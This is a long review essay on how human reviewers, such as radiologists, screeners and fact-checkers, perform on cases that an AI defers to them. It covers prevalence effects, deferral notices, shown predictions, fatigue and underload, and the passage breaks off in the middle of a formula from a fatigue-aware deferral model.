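People demand more evidence when targets are rare, so they miss more of them. Psychologists call this the prevalence effect. In *Rare targets are often missed in visual search*, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) asked twelve observers to look for tools among pictures of other objects on a noisy background. The observers missed 7 percent of the tools when half of the displays contained one, and 30 percent when one display in 100 did. They were also much quicker to answer correctly that no tool was there at the lower rate. Each observer made 2,000 searches at that rate, only about 20 of which contained a tool. In a later version with realistic X-ray images of luggage, observers missed 20 percent of the targets when half the bags held one and 46 percent when 2 percent did.

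Wolfe, Brunelli and colleagues (2013) found in *Prevalence effects in newly trained airport checkpoint screeners* that training does not remove the effect. According to Scientific American's *Baggage Screeners Detect Danger Better with More Danger to Detect*, the screeners looked for guns, knives and bombs in X-rays of five sets of bags, of which only the fourth contained many. They were better at spotting the weapons in that set, and the improvement carried over into the fifth, where weapons were rare again. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that, of seven remedies for the effect tested in an earlier set of laboratory experiments, only bursts of frequent targets with feedback worked, and these also increased false alarms.

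Radiologists are harder to test at work, because nobody can raise the rate of cancer in a clinic's cases much without the staff noticing. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, added 100 old mammograms, half of them with cancer, to the normal work of a hospital's screening service over nine months. This raised the rate only from about 0.3 percent to about 1 percent. Each test case went to one of fourteen radiologists, who read it as an ordinary patient's. Nine months later, six of the fourteen read all 100 cases in about three hours, knowing they were in a study.

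The radiologists missed 30 percent of the cancers in the clinic and 12 percent in the study session. Seven of the 15 cancers missed in the clinic were found by all six readers in the session, so these seven were plainly visible to people who expected cancer. The false-alarm rate was 20 percent in the clinic and 27 percent in the session, a difference that could be due to chance.

The comparison has an obvious weakness, since the clinic and the session differed in more than their base rates. Evans and colleagues reply that radiologists should have been more motivated in the clinic, where they thought they were dealing with real patients. That addresses differences in effort, but not in the threshold for recall. Because a needless recall harms nobody in a study, radiologists had a reason to recall more freely there, whatever the base rate.

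Laboratory experiments avoid this problem. Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, analysed 62 comparisons from 29 publications, each between a low base rate and one near 50 percent. Observers' thresholds were 1.8 standard deviations higher at the low base rate, a very large effect that did not reliably differ between professionals and novices. Observers' d′ showed no reliable difference between the base rates. The true shift in thresholds may be somewhat smaller, because smaller studies tended to report larger shifts and weaker results may have gone unpublished.

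The meta-analysis offers evidence on whether reviewers look more carefully when targets make up more of the queue. Researchers distinguish the threshold for calling something a target from the threshold for giving up the search. The quick answers in the 2005 experiment suggest that both shift when targets are rare. If people searched longer at higher base rates and found targets they would otherwise never have seen, d′ should rise. Caruso and colleagues estimate a rise of 0.13 standard deviations, with a margin of error from a slight fall to a rise of 0.37, so there might be a small gain. They had few data on base rates between 10 and 30 percent, where the hospital's deferred queue would fall.

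Some kinds of target can be rare even when targets overall are common. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* reports on a game in which players searched luggage for 78 kinds of illegal item. They found 92 percent of the items that appeared more than 1 percent of the time, but only 27 percent of those that appeared less than 0.15 percent of the time. Similarly, a queue in which 12 percent of cases are cancers could include types of cancer that the radiologist almost never sees.

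### Whether reviewers notice that the base rate has changed

A reader can choose the right threshold only if she has some idea of the base rate. In the laboratory, observers often learn it from feedback after every answer, and Caruso and colleagues found larger threshold shifts in experiments that gave this feedback. Radiologists seldom find out so quickly whether they were right.

*Effects of prevalence and feedback in the identification of blast cells* (Lyu, Trueblood and Wolfe, 2025) reports an experiment in which 25 novices and 21 laboratory professionals looked for blast cells, often a sign of leukaemia, in images of white blood cells. Half of the first 120 images showed blasts, and 20 percent of the next 240 did. Everyone did the task once with feedback on each answer and once without. With feedback, both groups became more reluctant to report a blast when blasts became rare, though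 the professionals changed less. Without feedback, neither group's threshold for reporting a blast changed reliably.

The result that matters most for deferral is that people who had feedback first kept their cautious threshold throughout the task without feedback. By the end of the first task, 20 percent of the images showed blasts, but in the second task half of them did again. A radiologist moved from the full set of scans to the deferred queue is in much the same position. If she keeps her old threshold, she makes 101 errors in the example above instead of the 80 she could have made.

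Telling reviewers the base rate may be a simple way to prevent this. Lyu and colleagues cite an earlier experiment with the same task in which stating the base rate at the start of each block shifted people's thresholds without any feedback. The hospital could tell its radiologist that about one deferred scan in eight shows cancer, as long as it updates that figure whenever it changes the coverage or retrains the AI. Lyu and colleagues describe a similar situation in large hospitals, where an automated analyser screens blood samples first. Technologists therefore see a higher share of abnormal cells, and the pathologists after them see a higher share still, though all of them may know that abnormal cells are much rarer among all patients.

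### Mammograms when half the women have cancer

In *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* (Al-Bazzaz, Janicijevic and Strand, 2024), three breast radiologists read 758 old screening mammograms from a Swedish hospital. Half came from women who were diagnosed with cancer within two years of the screening, and half from women who stayed healthy. Two radiologists read each mammogram separately. If either flagged it, two of the three discussed it and decided whether to recall the woman, as is usual in Swedish screening. Nobody told them how many of the women had cancer. At least six weeks later, they reread the same mammograms with advice from a commercial AI.

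The table compares their decisions with the hospital's original ones. The d′ values come from applying the standard formula to the published counts, as if each pair of readers were one person. The formula converts the hit rate and the false-alarm rate into positions on a bell curve and subtracts the second from the first.

| | Sensitivity | Specificity | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original screening | 61% | 98% | 2.4 |
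| Study, without AI | 81% | 67% | 1.3 |
| Study, with AI | 75% | 86% | 1.8 |
| AI alone | 69% | 96% | 2.2 |

Without AI, the study radiologists found 75 more cancers than the original readers, but they also recalled 124 healthy women, compared with the original readers' six. Al-Bazzaz and colleagues think the radiologists gradually realised that cancer was common in the set and unintentionally lowered their thresholds. The researchers expect the same to happen when an AI sorts mammograms and sends the riskiest ones to a radiologist.

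A lower threshold can't be the whole explanation, though. If only the threshold had moved and d′ had stayed at 2.4, a sensitivity of 81 percent would have come with a specificity of about 94 percent. The actual specificity was 67 percent, so the study radiologists were also worse at telling the two groups apart. This is not surprising, because they were different people from the original readers and lacked the earlier images, biopsy history and reported symptoms that the original readers could consult. The scoring may also have favoured the original readers, since their recalls led to many of the diagnoses that later counted as correct.

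The study is therefore better evidence for the direction of the threshold shift than for its size. Al-Bazzaz and colleagues call their share of cancers extremely high and doubt that sorting by risk would often produce a similar one. In the invented queue, 12 percent of cases are cancers. The researchers also chose both groups of women at random, whereas an AI would defer the cases it was uncertain about, so the study can't show how radiologists handle a queue of unusually hard scans.

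In the session with AI advice, the radiologists moved towards the AI's threshold for flagging, which an earlier study had set to match the average radiologist's specificity in ordinary screening, where cancer is rare. They found 16 cancers that they had missed without the AI, but missed 39 that they had found without it. They were more likely to drop a correct suspicion when the signs were subtle, such as a slight asymmetry between the breasts, than when they were clear, such as calcium deposits. A deferred queue would contain many subtle cases. If the hospital shows its radiologist scores calibrated on all 10,000 scans, those scores could counteract the effect of the queue's higher base rate, which would otherwise lead her to flag scans more readily.

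### A study in which the effect ran the other way

Pesenti and colleagues recruited volunteers online to review cases deferred by an AI. They told the volunteers that the AI had sorted pictures of galaxies into "smooth" and "non-smooth" but had passed 150 of them to a person to be safe. The analysis included 226 participants, who each classified 150 pictures. The share of smooth galaxies was 90 percent for one group, 50 percent for another and 10 percent for a third. All three groups saw pictures from the same two pools, and nobody learned whether their answers were right.

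The prevalence effect predicts that people will do worst on whichever type is rare. These participants did worst on whichever type was common:

| Galaxies shown | Accuracy on smooth | Accuracy on non-smooth | Share of answers that were "smooth" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% smooth | 62% | 86% | 57% |
| 50% smooth | 72% | about 78% | 47% |
| 10% smooth | 79% | about 65% | 39% |

(The two approximate figures follow from each group's overall accuracy, and the last column follows from the other two.)

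Overall accuracy was 75 percent in the balanced group and about 65 percent in the two unbalanced groups, where always giving the more common answer would have scored 90 percent. The loss again came mainly from the threshold. The figures imply a d′ between about 1.2 and 1.4 in all three groups, so participants could tell the galaxies apart about equally well, but those in the unbalanced groups moved their thresholds in the wrong direction.

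Pesenti and colleagues suggest that the participants expected a roughly even mix of answers, like students who doubt themselves after choosing "C" four times in a row on a multiple-choice exam. The last column of the table fits this explanation, because both unbalanced groups' answers were closer to an even split than they would have been with the balanced group's accuracy on each type of galaxy. At that accuracy, the group with 90 percent smooth galaxies would have answered "smooth" 67 percent of the time, but the actual share was 57 percent. The group with 10 percent smooth galaxies would have answered "smooth" 27 percent of the time, but the actual share was 39 percent.

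Pesenti and colleagues' own evidence is weaker. In an exploratory analysis, they found that in the unbalanced groups, but not the balanced one, a switch from one answer to the other was more likely to be wrong after a longer run of identical answers. This pattern would appear even if participants judged every picture independently, so it is weak support for the paper's interpretation that long runs made people uneasy. When 90 percent of galaxies are smooth, a long run usually consists of "smooth" answers, so the switch is to "non-smooth", which is usually wrong because non-smooth galaxies are rare. Given the accuracies in the table, if judgments were independent, a switch would be right about 64 percent of the time after a single answer and 43 percent of the time after a run of five.

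Another possible explanation is what psychologists call prevalence-induced concept change. In its best-known demonstration, described by Lyu and colleagues, people judge whether dots are blue or purple. When blue dots become rare and nobody gives feedback, people start to call more of the purplish dots blue. According to Lyu and colleagues, this happens most reliably when people have no feedback, don't know the base rate and have no clear standard for the category. The galaxy participants had no feedback and no information about the mix, and "smooth" is not a sharply defined category. In *How one block of trials influences the next*, a large online experiment with pictures of skin lesions, the usual prevalence effect appeared only with feedback and may have reversed slightly without it.

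Most radiologists differ from the galaxy participants in ways that should matter. They have years of experience with how rare cancer is, a professional standard for what counts as suspicious, and patients who suffer if they are wrong. The pictures were also easier than the cases in a real deferred queue, because Pesenti and colleagues removed those on which earlier volunteers had disagreed most. Still, the study is direct evidence against the assumption in most deferral algorithms that a reviewer's accuracy on a case doesn't depend on the other cases in her queue.

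### More detections without better judgment

The mammogram studies can't show which of these patterns a hospital should expect, because half of the women in both test sets had cancer. A radiologist who had correctly worked out the base rate would behave the same as one who merely assumed that about half of her answers should be positive. In both studies, readers who saw this even mix recalled a little under 60 percent of the women, which is consistent with either explanation.

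Suppose that in the invented hospital's queue d′ is 2 and both kinds of error are equally bad. The radiologist who knows that 12 percent of the scans show cancer finds 60 of the 120 cancers and recalls 20 healthy patients. The one who assumes that half of them do uses a threshold of 1.00, finds 101 of the cancers and recalls 140 healthy patients. Her sensitivity is 84 percent, compared with her colleague's 50 percent, but she makes twice as many errors and is no better at telling a cancer from a harmless shadow. If a missed cancer is 20 times as bad as a needless recall, her threshold is the better one.

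A hospital that counted only the cancers a radiologist found in its deferred queue would conclude that she had become better at detecting cancer, even if she had only become more willing to report it. To distinguish the two, the hospital would also need her false-alarm rate, measured on the same scans once among ordinary cases and once in the deferred queue.

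## How reviewers react to being told that the AI deferred

The radiologist in the example knows before she opens any scan in her deferred queue that the AI wasn't confident enough to decide it alone. The hospital could remind her of this with a label on each scan, and it could show or withhold the AI's provisional answer. Old records come from radiologists who worked without an AI, so an engineer who uses them to estimate the joint loss assumes that these choices make no difference.

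Telling reviewers that the AI was unsure may affect how they judge a case. The radiologist might look harder at the scan, or she might take the missing answer as a sign that the AI found nothing. *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (2026) argues that people interpret an abstention according to what they have been told about the AI's policy for abstaining. Its experiment therefore requires participants to show that they understand whether the AI may abstain before they make any judgments. Pesenti and colleagues gave all their galaxy volunteers the same explanation of why the AI had deferred, so their study can't isolate the effect of that explanation.

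### Four messages about the same photographs

*Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction* (Bondi, Koster and colleagues, 2021) varied what reviewers were told while keeping the cases the same. The cases were photographs from motion-triggered cameras in the Serengeti. About 70 percent of these photographs contain no animal because heat or wind set the camera off. An AI scores each photograph for how likely it is to contain an animal and defers those with scores in a middle range, which the researchers set so that about 1 percent were deferred. They estimate that people would then check about 1,000 photographs a month instead of 109,000, which would take at most three hours instead of 302. The AI was right on 97.8 percent of the photographs it kept and 57.7 percent of those it deferred.

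The 198 participants, recruited online, each judged 80 photographs on which the AI had deferred. For a quarter of the photographs, they saw no message about the AI. For the rest, they saw that the AI had deferred, what it predicted, or both. Nobody told them that the AI had deferred on all 80.

| | Prediction hidden | Prediction shown |
|---|---|---|
| Deferral not mentioned | 58.4% | about 56.5% |
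| Deferral mentioned | 61.9% | about 59% |

(The approximate figures follow from the averages that the researchers published for each row and column.)

Participants were most accurate when they were told that the AI had deferred but not what it had predicted. Bondi and colleagues suggest that the notice led people to expect a difficult photograph and concentrate harder, but they did not record how long participants took. Two experts who work with these photographs also took the survey. Both did better when told that the AI had deferred, although their results varied differently across the four messages.

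### How a prediction can make reviewers worse

The photographs that the AI got wrong were also harder for participants. Without a prediction on screen, participants were right on 66.3 percent of the photographs that the AI got right, but on only 50.5 percent of those it got wrong, where guessing would have scored 50 percent. This limits what deferral can achieve, because a reviewer adds most where the AI is wrong. An animal on the horizon, for example, can be as hard for a person to see as for a machine. Jabbour and colleagues found a similar overlap among clinicians. Without any AI, clinicians chose the right treatment 76 percent of the time for conditions on which the AI was mostly right, and 62 percent of the time for those on which it was mostly wrong.

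Shared difficulty also helps explain how showing people the AI's prediction can do harm. Seeing a prediction increased participants' agreement with the AI by 11.6 percentage points when they were unsure of their answer and by 4.5 points when they were confident. Most people already agreed with the AI on photographs it got right, so showing the prediction alone raised their accuracy by only 5.1 points. Fewer people already agreed with it on photographs it got wrong, so the prediction could change more answers, and accuracy fell by 8.7 points to 41.9 percent.

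The overall loss of about 1.8 points depends on the sample, which Bondi and colleagues chose so that the AI was right on half the photographs. The AI was right on 57.7 percent of all the deferred photographs, and at that rate the same effects would give a loss of about 0.7 points. If it were right on more than 63 percent, showing its prediction would improve accuracy, provided people responded to it in the same way.

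However, that calculation describes people who see a prediction with no warning that the AI deferred. A reviewer of deferred cases has the warning, so the bottom row of the table fits her situation better. Showing the prediction lowered accuracy by about 3 points there too, but apparently for another reason. With the warning, wrong predictions no longer pushed accuracy below chance, so most of the loss must have come from photographs on which the AI was right, where the averages imply that accuracy fell from roughly 73 to 67 percent. Perhaps some participants, told that the AI had deferred but predicted no animal, took this as a reason to choose the opposite answer. If so, the loss would be larger if more of the predictions were right.

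This reconstruction is rough, and it is consistent with the 66.3 percent above only if that figure covers just the photographs with no message. But Bondi and colleagues attribute the figure to both conditions without a prediction.

### Withheld predictions and missed treatments

A notice of deferral did not help the clinicians in Jabbour and colleagues' experiment in the same way. The clinicians decided every case themselves and treated the first three patients without AI. For the next six patients, 125 clinicians saw all the AI's predictions. The other 134 saw a notice of deferral in place of any prediction likely to mislead them.

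The mechanism that withheld predictions used the patients' true diagnoses, which no working system could do. It hid every wrong prediction, along with enough right ones to make up about 11 percent of the total. The experiment therefore tests how people respond to nearly perfect withholding. These are the results for the conditions on which the AI was mostly wrong:

| | Treatment accuracy | Needed treatments missed | Unneeded treatments given |
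|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 62% | 31% | 40% |
| Wrong predictions shown | 50% | 41% | 55% |
| Predictions withheld | 55% | 42% | 41% |

Withholding the predictions prevented the extra unneeded treatments but not the extra missed ones. The difference between 55 and 62 percent accuracy could be due to chance, but the rise in missed treatments from 31 to 42 percent is statistically reliable. The evidence counts against tiredness as the cause of this rise. Clinicians always saw the patients without AI first, but for the conditions on which the AI was mostly right, they missed slightly fewer treatments among the later patients.

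Jabbour and colleagues suggest that some clinicians took a deferral to mean that the AI had found no sign of the condition. Everyone in this group had confirmed before continuing that the AI "may or may not believe the patient has the condition", but they may not have kept this in mind. The clinicians' diagnoses, which they gave separately from their treatments, partly support this explanation. Without AI, they recognised 61 percent of the conditions that were present and wrongly diagnosed 28 percent of those that were absent. When the AI deferred, both figures fell by 7 percentage points. Using the same formula as for the mammogram readers, d′ was about 0.9 in both cases, so clinicians seem to have required more evidence before diagnosing a condition without getting worse at telling whether it was present. However, neither fall is statistically reliable, and the treatment decisions don't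 fit a simple shift in threshold, because clinicians gave about as many unneeded treatments as they did without AI.

The other explanation is that clinicians still saw the AI's estimates for some of the three possible causes, and these came to mind more easily than the cause the AI had left out. That could not happen to a radiologist who answers a single yes-or-no question about each scan. If this explains most of the missed treatments, the result may not apply to her.

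Missed treatments rose by 13 points among clinicians who had never used a decision-support tool in their practice and by 2 points among those who had. This suggests that reviewers might learn what a deferral means. But the comparison was exploratory, and the experienced group was also older and included a higher share of physicians. Until someone tests whether practice helps, hospitals have reason to worry that deferrals could lead radiologists to miss more cancers.

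### Fact-checkers who saw the AI's probability

*Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2025) is more favourable to showing predictions. Its August 2026 version reports an experiment in which people recruited online judged whether statements based on Wikipedia were true. Participants could search the web and saw predictions from GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model without internet access, in the form of calibrated probabilities. They earned 35 cents for each right answer, and greater accuracy raised their chance of winning a further $20. After judging each statement, they learned whether it was true.

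In the first stage, 1,501 people judged 30 statements each with the AI's probability on screen. When that probability was 0.5, and so gave no guidance, they were right 62 percent of the time. When it was below 0.33 or above 0.69, they would have done better by copying the AI, mainly because they were too confident in what they had found out themselves. Of the statements they called definitely false, 29 percent were true. Agarwal and colleagues contrast this with an earlier study of professional radiologists, who judged their own ability well but gave the AI's information too little weight.

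These results led to a policy in which the AI decides the statements outside that range and people decide the rest with its probability in front of them. In the second stage, 2,000 people tested this policy against several others:

| Who decides | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| AI decides everything (calculated) | 73.3% |
| People decide everything, prediction hidden | 68.9% |
| People decide everything, prediction shown | 72.3% |
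| AI decides confident cases, prediction hidden on the rest | 74.7% |
| AI decides confident cases, prediction shown on the rest | 74.9% |

The best policy automated confident cases and showed the prediction on uncertain ones, but nearly all of its advantage came from automation. Showing predictions added 3.5 points when people decided every case, but only 0.2 points, well within chance, when the AI had already taken the confident ones. A prediction helps most when the AI is confident, and selective deferral removes those cases from the reviewer's queue. Agarwal and colleagues also calculated that the best statistical rule for combining each participant's answer with the AI's probability was 75.3 percent accurate, so participants would have gained little by using the predictions better.

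The experiment also measured effort by how long participants spent on each statement. They spent about 40 percent less time when the AI's probability was 1 than when it was 0.5. Showing the probability instead of hiding it cut the time by 7 seconds on statements the AI rated above 0.75. On statements rated between 0.25 and 0.75, it cut the time by only 1 second, which could be due to chance. Deferral therefore keeps people from seeing most of the predictions that would make them spend less time checking.

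These timings are also some evidence against the suggestion that people generally concentrate harder when they learn that the AI was unsure. Participants did not spend longer on the middling statements when they saw the probability. But they were earning money for right answers and may already have been trying hard, whereas Bondi and colleagues paid everyone a flat £7.

Agarwal and colleagues also work out when hiding a prediction would be better. Suppose the AI gives half of the deferred statements a 0.4 probability of being true and the other half 0.6. Someone who can't see these figures knows only that deferred statements are true half the time. Showing the figures is better if people's average accuracy at 0.4 and 0.6 is higher than their accuracy at 0.5. This holds for every pair of this kind if the graph of accuracy against probability is convex, or curved upwards like a bowl. The measured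 graph had roughly this shape, but it was fairly flat in the middle, so showing the figures gained little. If people cut their effort sharply as soon as the AI leaned one way, the graph could bulge in the middle instead, and hiding the figures would be better. They cite a field experiment by Dell'Acqua on recruiters, in which a less precise AI signal led to more accurate decisions.

The value of deferral depends on the AI. Agarwal and colleagues combined results from their 2024 participants with predictions from GPT-5.6 Sol, a leading model of mid-2026, which was right on 86.4 percent of statements with web search. With this model, the best policy would send people 13.9 percent of statements, down from 45.5 percent with the older model, and its accuracy advantage over full automation would fall from 2.3 percentage points to 0.4. Each additional right answer would then take about 35 reviews,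 up from about 20. The estimate assumes that people would respond to a given probability the same way whichever model produced it.

### Why the two experiments disagree

The disagreement is smaller than it seems, because the evidence for showing the prediction on deferred statements is a gain of only 0.2 points. That leaves the question of why the prediction made people who judged photographs less accurate but barely changed the fact-checkers' accuracy.

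| | Photographs | Statements |
|---|---|---|
| Extra information for reviewers | None | Web search |
| AI accuracy on the deferred cases shown | 50% overall | 50% to 69%, depending on the statement |
| Form of the prediction | "Animal" or "no animal" | Calibrated probability |
| Pay | Flat fee | Bonus for accuracy |

The form of the prediction probably matters a good deal. A label such as "no animal" looks the same whether the AI's score was close to the threshold or far from it, while a reviewer who sees a probability of 0.55 can tell that she should rely mainly on her own judgment. Bondi and colleagues' participants also had reason to trust the labels too much, because the AI was right on nine of the ten practice photographs but only half of the real ones. The fact-checkers learned the truth after each answer, so they could adjust their trust. But the probability may not need to be exact.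 When people decided every statement, those who saw one of just three probabilities, for "likely false", "uncertain" and "likely true" cases, did as well as those who saw the exact probability.

But a notice of deferral should also warn people not to rely on the prediction shown with it, and adding the prediction still lowered participants' scores by about 3 points. Differences in the information available to reviewers may explain part of this. Someone who doubts a statement can look it up, which GPT-4o could not do. People's unaided assessments correlated only weakly with the AI's, at 0.13 among true statements and 0.20 among false ones. Someone who doubts a photograph can only look again at the pixels the AI has already processed. Whether the radiologist has useful extra information would depend on the scan, since surgical records can explain an old scar but not a blurred image.

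The sampling is a less convincing explanation. It accounts for much of the loss when people saw only the prediction. It does not account for the loss when they also knew that the AI had deferred, if that loss came from photographs the AI got right. Pay could have mattered in either setting, because people who gain nothing from accuracy have less reason to check a prediction before accepting or rejecting it.

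The fact-checking experiment doesn't show whether the word "deferred" matters, because Agarwal and colleagues gave every message as a probability to avoid effects of wording. Their method assumes that a message affects accuracy only through the probability it conveys. The missed treatments in Jabbour and colleagues' experiment are a reason to doubt this, since the clinicians had confirmed that a deferral didn't indicate whether the patient had the condition.

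An experiment could separate these explanations by using a random sample of the cases that a real system defers. Reviewers would see no prediction, a label or a calibrated probability, each with or without a notice of deferral. Half of the reviewers in each of these six groups would also get information that the AI lacks, such as the photographs taken just before and after, and half would earn a bonus for accuracy. If the form of the prediction causes the loss seen with a label, showing a probability instead should remove it. If shared difficulty causes the loss, it should persist with a probability and shrink when reviewers have the extra photographs. If pay causes it, it should largely disappear among reviewers who earn the bonus.

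The experiment should also vary how often the AI is right on the cases it defers. It was right on about 10 percent of the predictions withheld from clinicians, half of the photographs, and between half and two-thirds of the deferred statements, but in the invented hospital it is right on 93 percent of the deferred scans. The AI's provisional answer would give the radiologist far more information than any of these participants got from a deferred case, and she would have more to lose by either ignoring it or accepting it without looking at the scan.

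## Whether a shorter, harder queue relieves underload

The clinicians in Jabbour and colleagues' experiment treated nine patients each, and Bondi and colleagues' participants judged 80 photographs. A radiologist would work through a deferred queue all day for years. Whether the queue would keep her more alert than reading every scan depends on why attention fails in monotonous work, and psychologists give two conflicting explanations.

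### Too little demand or too much

Psychologists often treat attention as a limited capacity, with each task using part of it. Young and Stanton, who apply their theory to car design, add in *Malleable attentional resources theory* that this capacity shrinks when the work demands little.

Suppose, in arbitrary units, that the radiologist has a capacity of 100 when fully engaged, and that a routine scan requires 20 and a hard one 70. She could handle a hard scan in the middle of a routine run if her capacity were fixed. But if an hour of routine scans has shrunk it to 40, the hard scan requires more than she has, and she may miss a tumour she would have seen on a busier morning.

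The rival explanation is that watching for rare events is itself tiring. Warm, Parasuraman and Matthews argue for this in *Vigilance Requires Hard Mental Work and Is Stressful*, against the traditional view, described by Grier (2003), that such tasks are tedious but harmless and that performance falls because people are under-stimulated. They reviewed studies of different types of task, how demanding people find them, brain activity and stress. People became less engaged and more distressed during these tasks, and more so when the task was harder. Helton and Russell (2015) set out the theory behind this explanation, in which the work uses up the particular mental resources it needs and not a general store of willpower.

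Reports of effort and distress don't rule out underload, since it can take a lot of effort to keep looking at something boring. The link with difficulty fits the underload account less well, because if low demand were the whole problem, a harder watch should do less harm.

Both accounts imply that the radiologist would benefit from no longer reading her 9,000 routine scans, which either shrink her capacity or drain it. The accounts differ on what should replace those scans. If low demand is the problem, a full day of hard scans should keep her sharp, and long waits between scans should hurt her performance. Hard scans should instead wear her down if the problem is fatigue, and waits should help as long as she can actually rest during them. A researcher could test the two accounts by giving radiologists the same hard scan after ten routine scans, after ten hard ones or after a ten-minute wait,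 both early and late in the day.

Measurements of radiologists at work fit the fatigue account somewhat better. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick, 2026) describes a study of trainee radiologists whose performance fell over each working day, partly recovered after midday breaks and recovered less towards the end of the week. It also cites a mammography workshop with 197 radiologists, in which specificity was 83 percent in the early morning and 72 percent in the late morning. *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues, 2026) cites an older study in which the share of correct recalls fell from 78 to 66 percent over 100 consecutive mammograms.

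On the other side is the study that Hemmerich and colleagues discuss, in which readers' ability to detect cancer did not fall over time. Time of day is also not the same thing as time spent reading. And none of these studies separates the effect of hard scans from that of routine ones, which is what a hospital would need to know before giving anyone a queue of hard scans alone. (Zhang and colleagues also mention a radiologist who made a critical misdiagnosis after reading 162 cases in a day, about three times the usual number, but one error can't show that the workload caused it.)

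### How many hours deferral saves

Suppose a routine scan takes the radiologist 30 seconds, a hard one takes her five minutes, and the 1,000 deferred scans are the hard ones. Reading all 10,000 scans would take her about 158 hours, with 75 spent on the routine scans and 83 on the hard ones. Deferral removes 90 percent of the scans but only 47 percent of the hours. If the hospital cut her hours by 90 percent to match the drop in scans, she would have 57 seconds for each hard scan.

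More generally, if a hard scan takes k times as long as a routine one and the AI defers a tenth of the scans, k/(k + 9) of the hours remain. That is 10 percent if all scans take equally long, 25 percent if hard ones take three times as long, and 53 percent in this example. A hospital that estimates its savings from the number of scans alone will overestimate them.

If the 10,000 scans arrive evenly over 20 eight-hour working days, reading them all is almost exactly a full-time job. After introducing deferral, the hospital could keep the radiologist on duty all day with only the scans the AI sends her, or it could pool deferred scans from several clinics until she has enough hard scans to fill all eight hours.

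| One radiologist's day | Reads every scan | Deferral, same staff | Deferral, fewest staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scans | 500 | 50 | 96 |
| Hard scans | 50 | 50 | 96 |
| Hours of reading | 7.9 | 4.2 | 8 |
| Wrong AI answers | 5 | 3.5 | 6.7 |
| Patients with cancer | 10 | 6 | 11.5 |

Wrong answers are seven times as common per scan in the deferred queue, but the number the reviewer meets in a day changes much less. She meets fewer than before if the hospital keeps all its staff, and only about a third more if it keeps as few as possible, because each scan takes much longer. If attention depends on how often wrong answers turn up per hour rather than per scan, deferral should therefore help much less than the sevenfold figure suggests.

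With the same staff, the radiologist also has nearly four hours a day without scans. In cancer screening, scans can usually wait a few hours, so she could read all 50 in the morning and see patients in the afternoon. A fraud analyst who has to rule on a payment before it goes through can't save up cases and has to wait for the next one. Under Young and Stanton's theory, this waiting could be worse than the routine cases it replaced, because it demands even less of the analyst.

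In *Task pre-loading*, Young, Birrell and Davidssen (2011) use the same theory to propose an adaptive system that gives operators extra work to counteract underload. The hospital could try a version of this by having its radiologist read a few ordinary scans before the first deferred one. But if the fatigue account is right, those scans would use up some of the attention the hospital wants to save for the hard ones.

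If the hospital keeps only as many radiologists as the deferred scans require, idle time disappears and the risk shifts to fatigue. Suppose it now has twelve radiologists who each read 500 scans a day. The AI would defer 600 of their 6,000 scans, which would take 50 hours to read, so seven radiologists with a combined 56 hours a day could do the work. Each would read about 86 hard scans a day, up from 50, with no easy ones in between. The two accounts disagree about whether the routine scans had been a drain or a rest.

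Neither account gives much reason to worry about a radiologist who spends half her day on hard scans and the other half on different work, because she avoids both long waits and eight hours of difficult judgments. But the hospital then saves money only if that other work is worth paying a radiologist to do.

### Cases that are hard for the AI but not for the reviewer

The example so far assumes that the AI defers scans that radiologists also find hard. The earlier experiments support this assumption on average, but whether it holds depends on the deferral rule and the kind of case.

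Pesenti and colleagues give the example of an airport scanner that keeps deferring bags with pointed but harmless objects. The screener learns to clear pointed objects quickly, and then clears a weapon that looks like the harmless ones. Her queue is monotonous even though the bags in it are hard for the machine to classify, so deferral has brought back the underload it was supposed to remove.

Deferral can also produce a queue that people enjoy. In *Human-AI Collaboration*, Hemmer, Westphal and colleagues (2023) asked 196 people recruited online to each sort 20 noisy photographs into 16 categories, such as "airplane" or "bear". The researchers chose which images to defer using Raghu and colleagues' method, which compares people's predicted errors with the AI's. Two groups saw only deferred images, but just one of them knew it. A third group saw randomly chosen images. Afterwards, everyone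 rated their satisfaction and their self-efficacy, or confidence in their ability to do the task.

| Images | Accuracy | Self-efficacy (1 to 7) | Satisfaction (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deferred, participants told | 84.5% | 5.29 | 3.65 |
| Deferred, participants not told | 83.7% | 5.37 | 3.62 |
| Random, no deferral | 67.1% | 4.63 | 3.35 |

Hemmer and colleagues conclude that delegation by an AI improves both performance and satisfaction. The AI alone was right on 75.8 percent of the test images, while the AI and the participants together reached 80.0 percent. The published figures imply that the AI deferred about a sixth of the images. It would have been right on only 60 percent of those.

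But the groups judged different images, so the 17-point gap doesn't show that deferral made anyone better at judging a given image. The method had picked images that people were likely to get right. Participants therefore had a shorter, easier queue, and it isn't surprising that they liked it more.

The role of self-efficacy is also uncertain. Hemmer and colleagues argue that delegation raised people's confidence, which improved their performance. But they measured confidence after the task, and people who have just sorted 20 fairly clear images have good reason to feel capable. The same correlation would appear if doing well had raised their confidence. The task took about ten minutes, which is too short to learn much about boredom or fatigue.

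Telling people about the deferral made no reliable difference to their accuracy, confidence or satisfaction. This is a further reason to doubt Bondi and colleagues' suggestion that a notice of deferral generally makes people concentrate harder.

The result suggests that the hospital's choice of deferral rule also affects how the work feels to the radiologist. A confidence threshold can send her blurred images that she reads no better than the AI, while the comparison rule favours scans that she reads better than it does. A queue made up mostly of blurred images would probably be more tiring and more discouraging, although Hemmer and colleagues did not test one.

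The radiologist could instead manage her own load by choosing which scans to hand to the AI. In *Cognitive Challenges in Human–Artificial Intelligence Collaboration*, Fügener, Grahl and colleagues found that joint performance on classification tasks improved when the AI delegated to people, but not when people delegated to the AI.

### Algorithms that allow for tired reviewers

FALCON, the system that Zhang and colleagues built, takes fatigue into account when it decides whether to defer. It assumes that a reviewer's accuracy first rises as she warms up and then falls as she tires. Let n be the number of cases she has already taken in the session. Up to the peak, which comes after m cases, her accuracy is

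start + (peak − start) × (n/m)²

and after that it is

floor + (peak − floor) / (1 + e^(k(n − h)))

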